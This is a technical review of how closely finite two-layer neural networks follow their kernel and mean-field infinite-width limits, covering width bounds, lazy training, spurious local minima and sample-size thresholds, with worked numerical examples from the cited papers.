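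Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability researchers and those developing a theory of training should cooperate. They compare interpretability to biology and the theory of training to physics, and hope that a theory derived from the training equations can put interpretability on firmer foundations. They expect such a theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and want an explicit statement of where it applies.

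## How wide a network must be for the kernel limit

The kernel limit is easier to analyse than the mean-field limit because training becomes linear, and proofs about it usually state an explicit width. Between 2018 and 2023, these widths fell from about n⁶ neurons for n training samples to about √n, but the n⁶ and √n proofs guarantee different things.

### From small movements to a fixed kernel

Take a network with the kernel scaling,

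f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x),

and fix each output weight a_i at +1 or −1 at random, so that training moves only the w_i. The inputs have length 1, and the loss is the sum of ½(y_j − f(x_j))² over the n training samples. Gradient descent moves neuron i at the velocity

dw_i/dt = (a_i/√m) Σ_j (y_j − f(x_j)) σ′(w_i·x_j) x_j.

In a fixed training time, each neuron therefore moves a distance of order 1/√m. Let Δ_i be this displacement, and expand the output around the initial weights w_i:

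f(x) = f_0(x) + (1/√m) Σ a_i σ′(w_i·x)(Δ_i·x) + (1/(2√m)) Σ a_i σ″(w_i·x)(Δ_i·x)² + …

The displacement Δ_i contains the factor a_i. The linear term multiplies it by another a_i, and since a_i² = 1, all m contributions can change the output in the same direction. Their sum is of order m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. In the quadratic term, squaring removes the sign from Δ_i and leaves a single random a_i. The contributions mostly cancel, as in a random walk, and their sum is of order √m × (1/√m) × (1/m) = 1/m. With 10,000 neurons, the linear term changes the output by about 1 and the quadratic term by about 0.0001.

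Dropping everything after the linear term gives the linearized network, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Its predictions u_i on the training inputs obey

du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j), with H_ij = (x_i·x_j) (1/m) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x_i) σ′(w_r·x_j).

The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs. It is an average over m random neurons, so it approaches a fixed matrix as m grows, and it stays close to that matrix during training as long as the neurons' weights barely change. Training the output weights as well adds a similar average of σ(w_r·x_i) σ(w_r·x_j) to H.

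The component of the error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). At t = 10, the component for eigenvalue 1 has almost vanished, while the component for eigenvalue 0.01 is still at about 90% of its initial size. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_0, therefore determines how long a perfect fit takes. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that training the linearized network ends at the one closest to the initial weights.

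### Widths that guarantee a perfect fit

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves that the kernel description holds for ReLU networks of finite width. It assumes that the labels are bounded and that the inputs have length 1. It also assumes that no two inputs are parallel, which ensures that λ_0 is positive. If the width m is at least of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ_0 t) at every time t.

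The sixth power comes from combining two worst-case estimates. The first bounds how far a neuron's weight vector can move during training. Its speed is at most √(n/m) times the length of the error vector. That length starts at about √(n/δ) and shrinks exponentially, so the total distance is at most about n/(λ_0 √(mδ)).

The other estimate limits how far a neuron can move before the kernel changes too much. For the ReLU, σ′ is either 0 or 1, so H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. A neuron that moves by R can switch only if w·x was initially within R of zero, which happens with probability about R. Summed over the n² entries of H, the change is at most about n²R/δ. This must stay below λ_0/4, so R can be at most about δλ_0/n². Requiring each neuron to move less than R gives a required width of about n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³).

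A smooth activation function makes the kernel less sensitive. *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling* (Caron, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that includes the ordinary kernel scaling as a special case and requires a width of order n⁴/(λ_0⁴δ).

Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a more general condition. The matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to all the weights has smallest singular value √λ_0. If this matrix changes by no more than √λ_0/4 over the distance the linearized network's weights must move to fit the data, the real network has a perfect fit close to the linear one. For smooth activations, rough bounds on these quantities show that a width of order n²/λ_0² is enough. The condition guarantees only that such a fit exists, but proofs that gradient descent finds it use similar conditions.

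The table gives the widths for n = 1,000 and λ_0 = δ = 0.1, leaving out constants.

| Source | Activation | Sufficient width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³) | 10^25 |
| Caron and colleagues | smooth | n⁴/(λ_0⁴δ) | 10^17 |
| Misiakiewicz and Montanari, existence only | smooth | n²/λ_0² | 10^8 |

Real networks need far fewer neurons than the theoretical bounds that contain a factor of n⁴. In an experiment by Caron and colleagues with n = 100 training samples, a network of 2,000 neurons with the ordinary kernel scaling reached almost zero training error, while n⁴ alone is 100 million.

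These guarantees cover only the training data. They hold for any bounded labels, even random ones, so they cannot show that the network predicts accurately on new inputs.

### Widths that guarantee good predictions

Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, instead ask how wide a network must be to achieve the best error rate that kernel methods can guarantee on new inputs. They train both layers and stop gradient descent before it fits the noise in the labels. Early stopping removes the dependence on λ_0, because training doesn't have to converge along the slowest directions.

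The result depends on two numbers, r and b. The first, r, measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. When r is at least ½, the limiting kernel can represent the target. The second, b, lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster. If 2r + b exceeds 1, training should stop after about T = n^(1/(2r+b)) steps. A width of about T^(2r) is sufficient when r is at least ½, and about T^(3−4r) when r is smaller.

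| r | b | Steps | Width | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | n^0.67 | n^1.33 | n^−0.33 |
| 1/2 | 1 | n^0.5 | n^0.5 | n^−0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | n^0.33 | n^0.67 | n^−0.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | n^0.4 | n^0.8 | n^−0.8 |

In the last three rows, the width is one over the mean squared error. This is the Monte Carlo rate again. The network needs enough random neurons to keep its sampling error no larger than the error from limited data. For rough targets, the proof requires more neurons than that, and the predictions are still worse.

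The width of √n applies when r = ½ and b = 1. Nguyen and Mücke list earlier proofs that reach the same accuracy with wider networks. One, for training only the output weights, requires about n neurons, and another, for SGD, requires exponentially many. A different earlier proof also requires only √n neurons, but it needs n^(7/4) training steps instead of √n. For 10,000 samples, that is 10 million steps instead of 100.

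To keep the weights near their starting point, the theorem requires a width that multiplies √n by d⁵ log⁴T, a factor the paper can reduce only by using more samples. With a million samples and 10 input dimensions, √n is 1,000, but the full expression gives about 2 × 10^11 neurons, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, so it excludes the ReLU.

### The distribution of trained outputs

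The kernel limit also predicts how much the outputs of separately initialized networks differ. With the factor 1/√m, the initial output at a given input is a sum of many small random terms, so it is approximately Gaussian. It stays Gaussian under linear training, with explicit formulas for its mean and variance at every time t.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the squared Wasserstein distance between this prediction and the outputs of real networks. Suppose many networks are trained from different random starts, and their outputs at one test input are paired with draws from the predicted Gaussian. The distance is the mean squared difference within the pairs when the pairing makes it as small as possible. At any fixed training time, it is at most of order log(m)/m for a network with m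 neurons, or about 0.0009 for 10,000 neurons if the constants are 1. The theorem covers networks in which both layers train, but it assumes that the activation function and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz, which again excludes the ReLU.

The bound also contains a term proportional to t⁸, which comes from rare initializations with a badly behaved kernel. This term can be made to shrink as fast as any power of m, and the paper concludes that the bound remains useful while t grows polynomially with the width. That conclusion looks too strong, because one of the two propositions behind the theorem gives an error of order (1 + t²)/m at a test input, and the printed theorem omits the t². With the t² included, the bound vanishes only if t grows more slowly than √m. For 10,000 neurons, t would have to be well below 100.

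Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, up to t = 10. The distance fell with width roughly as a power law. This was a very easy test because each network had only one training point to fit.

The paper suggests that the true rate is better than log(m)/m, because at initialization the squared distance falls like 1/m². This distance can fall faster than the Monte Carlo error because the limit already includes the randomness of the initial weights. It is a distance between two distributions, so a single trained network can still be far from the average prediction.

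### Lazy training at a fixed width

Large width isn't the only way to make training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output is close to zero at the start and a large enough factor α multiplies it. Their criterion for the squared loss is that

(distance from the outputs to the labels) × (curvature) / (slope)²

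is much smaller than 1 at the start, where slope and curvature describe how the outputs depend on the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both the slope and the curvature by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α. Small weight changes are then enough to fit the labels, and the slopes have no time to change.

For a two-layer network with a factor c(m) in front of the sum, the ratio is on average at most of order

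1/√m + 1/(m c(m)).

When c(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With the mean-field factor c(m) = 1/m, the second term equals 1 at every width.

Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-layer ReLU student and a teacher of three neurons. They varied the size of the initial weights, which has the same effect as varying α because doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four. With two input coordinates, students with small initial weights learned the directions of the teacher's neurons. Students with large initial weights also reached almost zero training loss, but their neurons hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, the error on new inputs rose with the initial scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearized network.

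Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional experiment with 200 student neurons and an explicit output factor α/m. At α = 0.1, the neurons grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. At α = 30, they barely moved, but the loss still fell. The ordinary kernel scaling corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, at this width. Changing α at a fixed width can therefore make a practical network lazier than the kernel scaling would, or richer than the mean-field scaling would.

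### Does the kernel limit make a network worse?

These experiments support the common criticism that widening a network under the kernel scaling brings it closer to a model that cannot learn features. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernel limit is the wrong infinite-width limit to study, and note that linearized networks often lead to overestimates of how much data a task requires. Caron and colleagues give an example in ten dimensions, with a single ReLU neuron as the target and 100 training samples. A network of 2,000 neurons with the kernel scaling fitted the training data almost perfectly but predicted poorly on new inputs. Networks of the same width that could learn features did significantly better.

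The criticism applies to the infinite-width limit, but real networks are finite and learn some features under either scaling. For a smooth activation, each neuron's contribution to the kernel H changes by about 1/√m. To first order, this change has the random sign a_i, so the average over m neurons changes by only about 1/m. The second-order changes don't cancel, but they are also of order 1/m. Feature learning is therefore a correction of order 1/m to the kernel limit, and theorists can calculate such corrections step by step.

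This reply is limited because the corrections are easy to calculate only while they are small, which is when the network learns few features. When they are large, each correction depends on the next in an endless sequence of equations, which any practical calculation has to cut off. Adding neurons also shrinks the corrections and reduces feature learning, which is a strong reason to prefer the mean-field scaling for tasks that depend on features. The kernel limit may still suit tasks in which the weights need to change only a little, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear.

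### Two limits of the same network

The same finite network can be widened toward either limit. For example, if we start with 128 neurons and increase the width m, the output factor can shrink like 1/√m or like 1/m, with step sizes to match. We can then usefully compare how closely each limit matches the original network's behavior.

Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, made this comparison by splitting the network's output into parts and working out how each part changes with width. The table includes a scaling between the two limits, whose output factor is m^(−3/4).

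| Part of the trained output | Kernel, 1/√m | Intermediate, m^(−3/4) | Mean-field, 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the initial weights | remains | shrinks like m^(−1/4) | remains |
| From the movement of either layer alone | remains | remains | remains |
| From both layers moving together | shrinks like 1/m | shrinks like 1/√m | remains |

The mean-field limit keeps every part, so it should be the better approximation. Golikov tested this with a reference network of 128 neurons on 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The mean-field limit followed the network's test loss more closely than the other limits did, except with very small step sizes, where the kernel limit was better. The part that the kernel limit loses is a product of two movements, so it shrinks faster than the other parts as the steps get smaller. The mean-field limit also starts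 with an output of exactly zero, unlike the real network.

Golikov (2020), in *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, repeated the comparison using the mean and variance of the outputs on test images across ten training runs, which is a stricter measure than the loss. The kernel limit stayed close to the 128-neuron network for only about 20 steps. The mean-field limit was far off at first because its output was zero, but it was closer than the kernel limit after about step 80.

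Golikov corrected the mismatch at the start of training by adding the finite network's random initial output to the mean-field limit as a fixed function. This corrected limit was the best approximation overall, which suggests that the mean-field limit describes the training of this network reasonably well and mainly lacks its random starting point. The experiment covered only one small network and one task with two classes, so it does not establish which limit is better in general.

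### Between the two scalings

Golikov showed that all output factors between 1/√m and 1/m lead to the same infinite-width limit. In this limit, the network's output starts at zero and a fixed kernel governs training, so training is fully lazy. The scalings differ only in how fast the network approaches this limit as m grows. In the laziness criterion of Chizat and colleagues, the term 1/(m c(m)) falls to 0.01 at the following widths.

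| Output factor c(m) | Term 1/(m c(m)) | Width at which it reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 1/√m | 10,000 |
| m^(−3/4) | m^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| 1/m | 1 | never |

At 10,000 neurons, a network with the factor m^(−3/4) may thus still learn noticeable features, although its limit learns none.

Golikov found 13 distinct limits for two-layer classifiers when the step sizes and initial weights can scale as arbitrary powers of the width, but none has all the basic properties of a finite network. A finite, nonzero initial output requires the factor 1/√m. With that factor, the kernel can change during training only if the step size grows with the width, but then the kernel is not finite. The correction that adds the initial output avoids this conflict because it is not a simple rescaling.

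Caron and colleagues combine lazy and rich training in a different way, by giving the neurons unequal output factors. Neuron j has the factor √λ_j, where

λ_j = γ/m + (1 − γ) c_j.

The c_j are a fixed, decreasing list of numbers that sum to 1 (for finite m, the list is cut off and rescaled). At γ = 1, this is the ordinary kernel scaling. At γ = 0.5 and c_1 = 0.5, the first neuron's factor stays at about 0.5 however wide the network becomes, so the neuron continues to move during training. Neurons far down the list behave as in the kernel limit.

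The many small neurons guarantee that training succeeds, while the few large ones learn features. For any γ above 0, the training error goes to zero if the width is at least of order n⁴/(λ_0⁴γ²δ), so this sufficient width is 100 times larger for γ = 0.1 than for γ = 1. Feature learning occurs if and only if γ is below 1, but here it means only that the neurons' responses change, whether or not the change is useful. The change was useful at least in the experiment with a single ReLU target, where networks with γ below 1 outperformed those with the kernel scaling.

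For γ below 1, the initial kernel of such a network remains random even at infinite width, as it is at finite width, because a few neurons keep a fixed share of the output and their random initial weights never average out. For example, if γ = 0 and the first K values of c_j are 1/K, the network is a network of K neurons, whatever the value of m.

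## Known cases where finite and infinite networks behave differently

The proofs that a finite network stays close to its mean-field limit assume conditions that real networks may not meet. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that the stability and convexity conditions in the 2025 theorem of Glasgow and colleagues can fail. Finite and infinite networks behave differently in several known cases. One or two extra neurons remove the difference in some of these cases, but no realistic number would in others.

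### Rare neurons that take over

If nothing limits the size of the weights, an infinite network can learn through a tiny fraction of its neurons. An example is a ReLU network with both layers trained on a single-index target with information exponent k = 4 in 10,000 dimensions. A typical neuron starts with an alignment of α = 0.01 with the hidden direction and needs a time of about 1/α² = 10,000 to align, ignoring constants.

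A few neurons start much better aligned. The fraction with an alignment of at least α is about e^(−dα²), again without constants. These neurons align sooner, but there are so few of them that they must grow by a large factor before they affect the output. The output weight grows at a rate proportional to the length of w, and w lengthens at a rate proportional to the output weight, so both grow exponentially. The neurons therefore need a further time of about dα² to make up for their small number.

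| Starting alignment α | Fraction of neurons | Time to align | Time to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | e^(−1) | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.05 | e^(−25) | 400 | 25 |
| 0.1 | e^(−100) | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | e^(−400) | 25 | 400 |

The best compromise is α = 0.1, where both times are about 100. For general k, Glasgow and colleagues put the crossover at α = d^(−1/k). The infinite network then learns in time of order d^((k−2)/k), but they expect a network of polynomial width to need d^((k−2)/2). At k = 4 and d = 10,000, these times are 100 and 10,000. A fraction e^(−100) is about one neuron in 10^43, so no real network contains such a neuron.

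The estimate for polynomial width leaves out logarithms that matter here. A finite network can also amplify its best-aligned neuron, whose alignment is about √(log(m)/d). By the same rough calculation, the network then learns in a time of about d/log(m) + log(m).

| Width m | Rough time to learn |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 million | 740 |
| 1 billion | 500 |
| 10^43 | 200 |

More neurons therefore help, but very slowly. The finite and infinite networks end up with the same function, but for a long period during training, the infinite network has fitted the target while the finite one has learned almost nothing. During that period, the function error is about as large as the target itself.

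Keeping the weights on a sphere and fixing the output weights removes the effect. Each neuron's output is then bounded, so a fraction e^(−100) of the neurons contributes at most about e^(−100) to the output. In the infinite network, as in the finite one, the aligned neurons have little effect on the output until they make up a non-negligible fraction of the network. The 2025 theorem for spherical weights covers k = 4, but only if the activation function equals the link function, so it doesn't apply to the ReLU network in this example.

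The example is consistent with the later theorem in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, even where that theorem allows weights to leave the sphere. The theorem's error bound contains the factor e^(CS), where S is the integral of the square root of the loss over the whole run. If the loss stays near 1 until t = 200, S is at least about 200, so the theorem also requires an astronomical width.

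### Neurons close to a saddle

Unusually poor starting positions can also make finite and infinite networks behave differently. At k = 2, the alignment grows like e^t, so a neuron that starts at α = e^(−20) needs 20 units of time to align. In that time, any small displacement of the neuron grows by the same factor, about 500 million. The displacement can push the neuron across α = 0, after which it aligns with the opposite direction.

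The damage is limited when few neurons flip. In 10,000 dimensions, a displacement of 0.0001 can flip only neurons that start within 0.0001 of zero alignment, which is about 0.8% of them. Each flipped neuron ends up at a distance of 2 from its twin, so the flipped neurons together add at most 0.016 to the coupling error. If the activation function is even, as He_2 is, they add nothing to the function error, because w and −w give the same output. With a hundred times as many neurons, the displacement and the share of neurons it can flip are both ten times smaller. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that a proof for single-index targets could exclude the worst-placed neurons from its stability condition.

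The mismatch is much worse if training draws a constant fraction of the neurons towards a saddle. For example, suppose that the alignments first shrink like e^(−t) for 20 units of time, because of the rest of the network, and that the pull then reverses. In the infinite network, a typical alignment falls from 0.01 to about 2 × 10^(−11), and the neurons take 25 more units to align after the reversal. In a network of a million neurons, random imbalances of about 1/√m = 0.001 keep pushing the neurons off the saddle, so their alignments never fall much below 0.001 and they take only 7 units to align after the reversal.

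Here the finite network learns sooner than the infinite one. To reproduce the infinite network's delay, its imbalances would have to be smaller than 2 × 10^(−11), which takes more than 10^21 neurons. Each further unit of time spent approaching the saddle multiplies that number by about 7. Glasgow and colleagues don't expect polynomially many neurons to be enough in such cases, but they looked for failures of this kind in simulations and found none. They speculate that adding a very small amount of noise could help. It would help in the invented example, where noise of size 0.001 in both networks would give both the same delay of 7 units.

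### Students with no spare neurons

In the cases so far, the finite network reached the same solution as the infinite one at a different time, but a narrow network can also get stuck at a worse solution. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens in a teacher-student setting. Both networks add up the outputs of their ReLU neurons, with no output weights and no factor 1/m. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. For each combination of teacher and student sizes up to 20 neurons, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts, using the exact loss instead of an estimate from samples.

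| Teacher neurons | Stuck, equal width | Stuck, one extra neuron | Stuck, two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

When the student and teacher had 20 neurons each, 94% of the runs got stuck. Safran and Shamir used exact computer arithmetic to prove that the end points lie next to true local minima, so these runs had not just stopped too early. The minima also exist in higher input dimensions and, when the dimension is large, for almost all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes.

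In the smallest example of this failure, the student and teacher networks have six neurons each. Five student neurons are each close to a different teacher neuron, but all tilt slightly towards the sixth teacher neuron, which is unmatched. The sixth student neuron points away from it. To improve the fit, this student neuron would have to rotate to the other side, but every small step in that direction raises the loss. An infinite network that starts with neurons in all directions already has some near every teacher neuron.

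Stuck networks can still predict fairly well. In the six-neuron example, the loss is 0.025, which leaves about 2.5% of the target's variance unexplained. For 20 neurons, the average loss at the minima is 0.033, or about 1% of the variance. A narrow network can therefore have a loss close to that of a perfect one even though its neurons are in the wrong positions.

Adding one or two neurons is a small change that can prevent these failures, but the table doesn't show that two are always enough. With one extra neuron, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to almost 50% as the teacher grows from 8 neurons to 19. The same could happen with two extra neurons for larger teachers, and Safran and Shamir say that such minima may exist in larger networks. Even where none of the 1,000 runs failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

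*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) examines why a single neuron can matter so much. In a network stuck at a local minimum, replacing one neuron, with weight vector w, by two neurons with weight vector w/2 each leaves the output unchanged. Moving the two apart, to w/2 + δ and w/2 − δ, can only raise the output, because ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is never smaller than ReLU(a + b). The output rises only for inputs near the boundary w·x = 0, where one of the two neurons is active and the other is not. If the predictions for those inputs are too low on average (giving more weight to inputs with a large δ·x), this change, which the unsplit neuron can't make, lowers the loss.

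Safran and colleagues prove that such a split turns the local minimum into a saddle point from which the loss can decrease. The proof requires a technical condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, which they checked numerically. The result covers only minima inherited from the smaller network, but the larger network can also have bad minima of its own, as the runs with one extra neuron show.

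Extra neurons also change the shape of the loss near the perfect solutions. When the student and teacher have the same width, the loss is strongly convex around each perfect solution, with a curvature of at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. Gradient descent that gets close enough therefore converges exponentially fast. With even one extra neuron, the perfect solutions form a continuous family, because two student neurons can share one teacher neuron in any proportion. The loss is then not convex near these solutions, and it also fails several weaker conditions that would guarantee fast convergence. Widening the network therefore removes traps but makes the end of training harder to analyse and possibly slower.

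### Equations for a fixed number of neurons

A theory of narrow networks, older than the mean-field limit, keeps the width m fixed and lets the input dimension d go to infinity instead. Saad and Solla (1995), in *On-line learning in soft committee machines*, derived it for student and teacher networks with sigmoid-shaped activations and Gaussian inputs, where SGD trains the student on a fresh example at every step.

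Two kinds of numbers describe the student: the alignment R_ij = w_i·u_j of student neuron i with teacher neuron j, and the overlap Q_ij = w_i·w_j of student neurons i and j. These are enough because every average in the equations of motion depends only on the joint distribution of the quantities w_i·x and u_j·x. Since the inputs x are Gaussian, this distribution is also Gaussian, and its covariances are the R_ij, the Q_ij and the fixed overlaps between teacher neurons. With three student and three teacher neurons, there are 9 alignments and 6 distinct overlaps, so 15 equations replace the 30,000 needed to track every weight when the inputs have 10,000 dimensions.

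The solutions typically show a plateau. At first, every student neuron becomes equally aligned with every teacher neuron, because that is the quickest way to lower the loss. The student neurons then remain nearly interchangeable until small differences between them grow and each aligns with its own teacher neuron. With random starting weights, the initial differences are of order 1/√d and grow exponentially, so the length of the plateau grows only as log d.

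Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks in the teacher-student setup*, proved that these equations become exact as d goes to infinity. They also found that when the student has more neurons than the teacher, the effect of the surplus neurons can depend on which layers are trained. If only the first layer is trained and the labels are noisy, the final error rises with the number of surplus neurons, because a neuron with a fixed output weight can't be switched off and SGD keeps perturbing its input weights. If both layers are trained, the final error stays constant or even falls as the student grows.

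### Width, step size and dimension together

The fixed-width equations and the mean-field limit describe different regions of one phase diagram, which Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) derive from one step of SGD in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*.

Let h be the ordinary step size, before the multiplication by m that is customary in mean-field theory. With the output factor 1/m, one example (x, y) moves neuron i by

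(h/m) (y − f(x)) σ′(w_i·x) x.

The overlap w_i·w_j then changes in two ways. One change is proportional to h/m and gives, on average, the motion under exact gradients. The other comes from the product of the two neurons' movements. It is proportional to (h/m)² |x|², and |x|² is about d. The second change is the effect of SGD noise, and its size relative to the first is of order

hd/m.

| Size of hd/m as d grows | Behaviour |
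|---|---|
| goes to 0 | Noise averages out, and SGD follows the exact gradient |
| stays constant | Noise and gradient both matter (Saad and Solla's equations) |
| grows, but more slowly than √d | Noise dominates, and the network learns badly |
| grows like √d or faster | No deterministic equations |

The last boundary arises because the noise changes the overlaps by about (hd/m)²/d per step, and smooth equations are valid only if that change is small. Saad and Solla's case has a fixed m and an h proportional to 1/d, and with noisy labels, training ends at an error above zero. The mean-field limit is in the first row, with m also going to infinity. The step size in mean-field theory is η = h/m, so the first row is the condition that η be much smaller than 1/d, which the theorems of Mei and colleagues also require.

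For example, with d = 10,000 and h = 0.01, the noise has its full effect on a network of 100 neurons, where hd/m = 1, but little effect on one of 10,000 neurons, where hd/m = 0.01. The narrow network would get the same reduction in noise from a step size 100 times smaller. Part of the apparent advantage of width can therefore come from smaller effective steps. But smaller steps require more training examples, because the network needs more steps and each uses a fresh example.

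But a small step size can't fully replace width. In the first row, a student with as many neurons as its teacher follows exact gradients, as in Safran and Shamir's experiments, and can end in the same local minima. Veiga and colleagues described their work as a study of the crossover between such narrow networks, which tend to get stuck, and wide ones, which converge to a global minimum.

### Too few samples per dimension

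In these theories, the network trains on a new example at every step. In practice, training reuses a fixed set of n samples, so a finite network can fail or succeed for reasons that the infinite-data limit leaves out. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) train only the first layer. They keep the ratio n/d fixed as n and d grow, and compute how large it must be for gradient descent to find the hidden directions.

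The main example is phase retrieval, where the label is the square of u·x and the network must find u. For a single neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the predicted threshold for success is about 6.0 samples per dimension. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, training began to succeed at about that value. The best known efficient methods need only 0.5 samples per dimension. Starting the same neuron from a good initial guess instead of a random one reduced the number of samples needed about fivefold, so most of the gap comes from the random start.

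The threshold comes from the shape of the loss near a saddle. In the first few steps, gradient descent learns the directions that appear in the gradient and fits some of the randomness in the samples. For phase retrieval, none of those directions is useful, so gradient descent can make progress only if the training loss curves downward in a direction that points towards u. Montanari and Wang prove that such a direction exists only if n/d exceeds a threshold, which they can compute. They hypothesize that gradient descent then follows this direction, and their simulations support this.

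This delay also produces grokking. At 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss of a single neuron fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The neuron aligned with u only later, and the gap between the two losses then closed.

Width lowers the threshold in two ways. First, when there is only one neuron, any movement of it changes the whole output, which adds a positive term to the curvature and makes the saddle harder to escape. In a wide network each neuron supplies only a fraction 1/m of the output, so this term nearly disappears. (Splitting a ReLU neuron and moving the halves in opposite directions cancels the same term.) Second, each neuron in a wide network has its own threshold, which depends on its bias, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these. But for targets like phase retrieval, no method can find u if n/d is too small, so below that point the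 network needs more data, however many neurons it has.

Montanari and Wang take the width to infinity only after n and d. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, instead let all three grow in proportion, so a network for 1,000-dimensional inputs might have 2,000 neurons and be trained on 5,000 samples. They analyse the first two steps of gradient descent with large step sizes, m^p and m^q, where p and q lie between 0 and ½. The first step adds at most one new direction to the weights, and only a target with information exponent 1 benefits. The second step adds q/(½ − p) further directions, rounded down. With q = 0.45, for example, it adds four directions if p = 0.4 but only one if p = 0.25.

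The directions a network can learn in its second gradient step depend on whether that step reuses the first step's samples. With fresh samples, the network is still limited to information exponent 1, but reusing samples lets it find directions with a larger exponent. In the first step, each training sample (x_i, y_i) changes the weights, shifting a neuron's response to x_i by an amount proportional to y_i d/n. This shift doesn't vanish when the number of samples n is proportional to the input dimension d. If the second step reuses the samples, its gradient therefore contains powers of the label, such as y_i². The target He_2 + He_3 has no linear part, but its square does, so the network can detect the target's direction.

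The usual mean-field equation has no such term because it assumes infinite data, which makes d/n zero. A finite network that reuses its data can therefore learn some targets faster than the infinite-width, infinite-data limit predicts. Narrow networks were already known to gain from reuse, and Moniri and Hassani show that the gain persists when the width grows with the dimension. They motivate their setting partly by arguing that infinitely wide networks hardly learn features, but that is true of the kernel limit, not the mean-field limit.

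A network trained repeatedly on the same samples eventually fits their noise. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied when this begins. For single-index targets with information exponent 1, they found that wide networks with many samples per dimension learn the feature first and overfit on a much slower time scale. An infinite-data limit can therefore describe training well early on but poorly later. Stopping before overfitting begins helps, but adding neurons doesn't make up for the missing data.

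### When one neuron does the work

Mean-field theory describes a feature by the share of neurons that respond to it. This makes little sense if the share amounts to one neuron or none. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally important features and each neuron comes to respond to one of them at random. In an infinite network, exactly a thousandth of the neurons respond to each feature, but a finite network may have no neurons for some features.

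| Width m | Average neurons per feature | Features with no neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

Even with 10,000 neurons, the number per feature typically varies between 7 and 13. If the output weights are fixed, the strength of each feature varies by about 30%. Reducing this variation to 1% takes 10,000 neurons per feature, or 10 million in all. Real training does better than this simple model because neurons repel each other and tend to move towards features that the network still lacks. But the model shows that the relevant width is the number of neurons per feature, so a network with thousands of neurons can still be narrow.

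A network can also rely on single neurons when it has many more than it needs. Whether it does so at large width depends on the penalty for increasing one neuron's weights. This penalty is easiest to calculate for Bayesian learning with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, where it is half the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the weights' prior probability. Suppose one neuron has to change the output by 1 on its own.

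| Output factor and activation | What the neuron needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m, ReLU | a·\|w\| = √m | √m |
| 1/m, ReLU | a·\|w\| = m | m |
| 1/m, bounded | a = m | m²/2 |

Under mean-field scaling, a solution that uses the whole population has a penalty of s·m, where s is the target's reduced entropy. With a bounded activation, a solution that relies on a single specialist neuron has a larger penalty once m exceeds 2s, so specialists disappear in wide enough networks. With the ReLU, both penalties are proportional to m, and specialists can persist at any width. The equivalence theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni avoids this problem by assuming bounded activations.

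Under the kernel scaling, fitting a target with one specialist neuron requires a total squared weight change of √m, where m is the number of neurons. Spreading small changes over all the neurons requires a total that doesn't grow with m, so the infinite network uses the spread-out solution. In high dimensions, however, a fixed kernel may need a very large total to fit a target that one neuron can represent directly. If that total is 10,000, the specialist requires less change in networks of up to 100 million neurons. A network of realistic width may then use a mechanism that is absent from its infinite-width limit.

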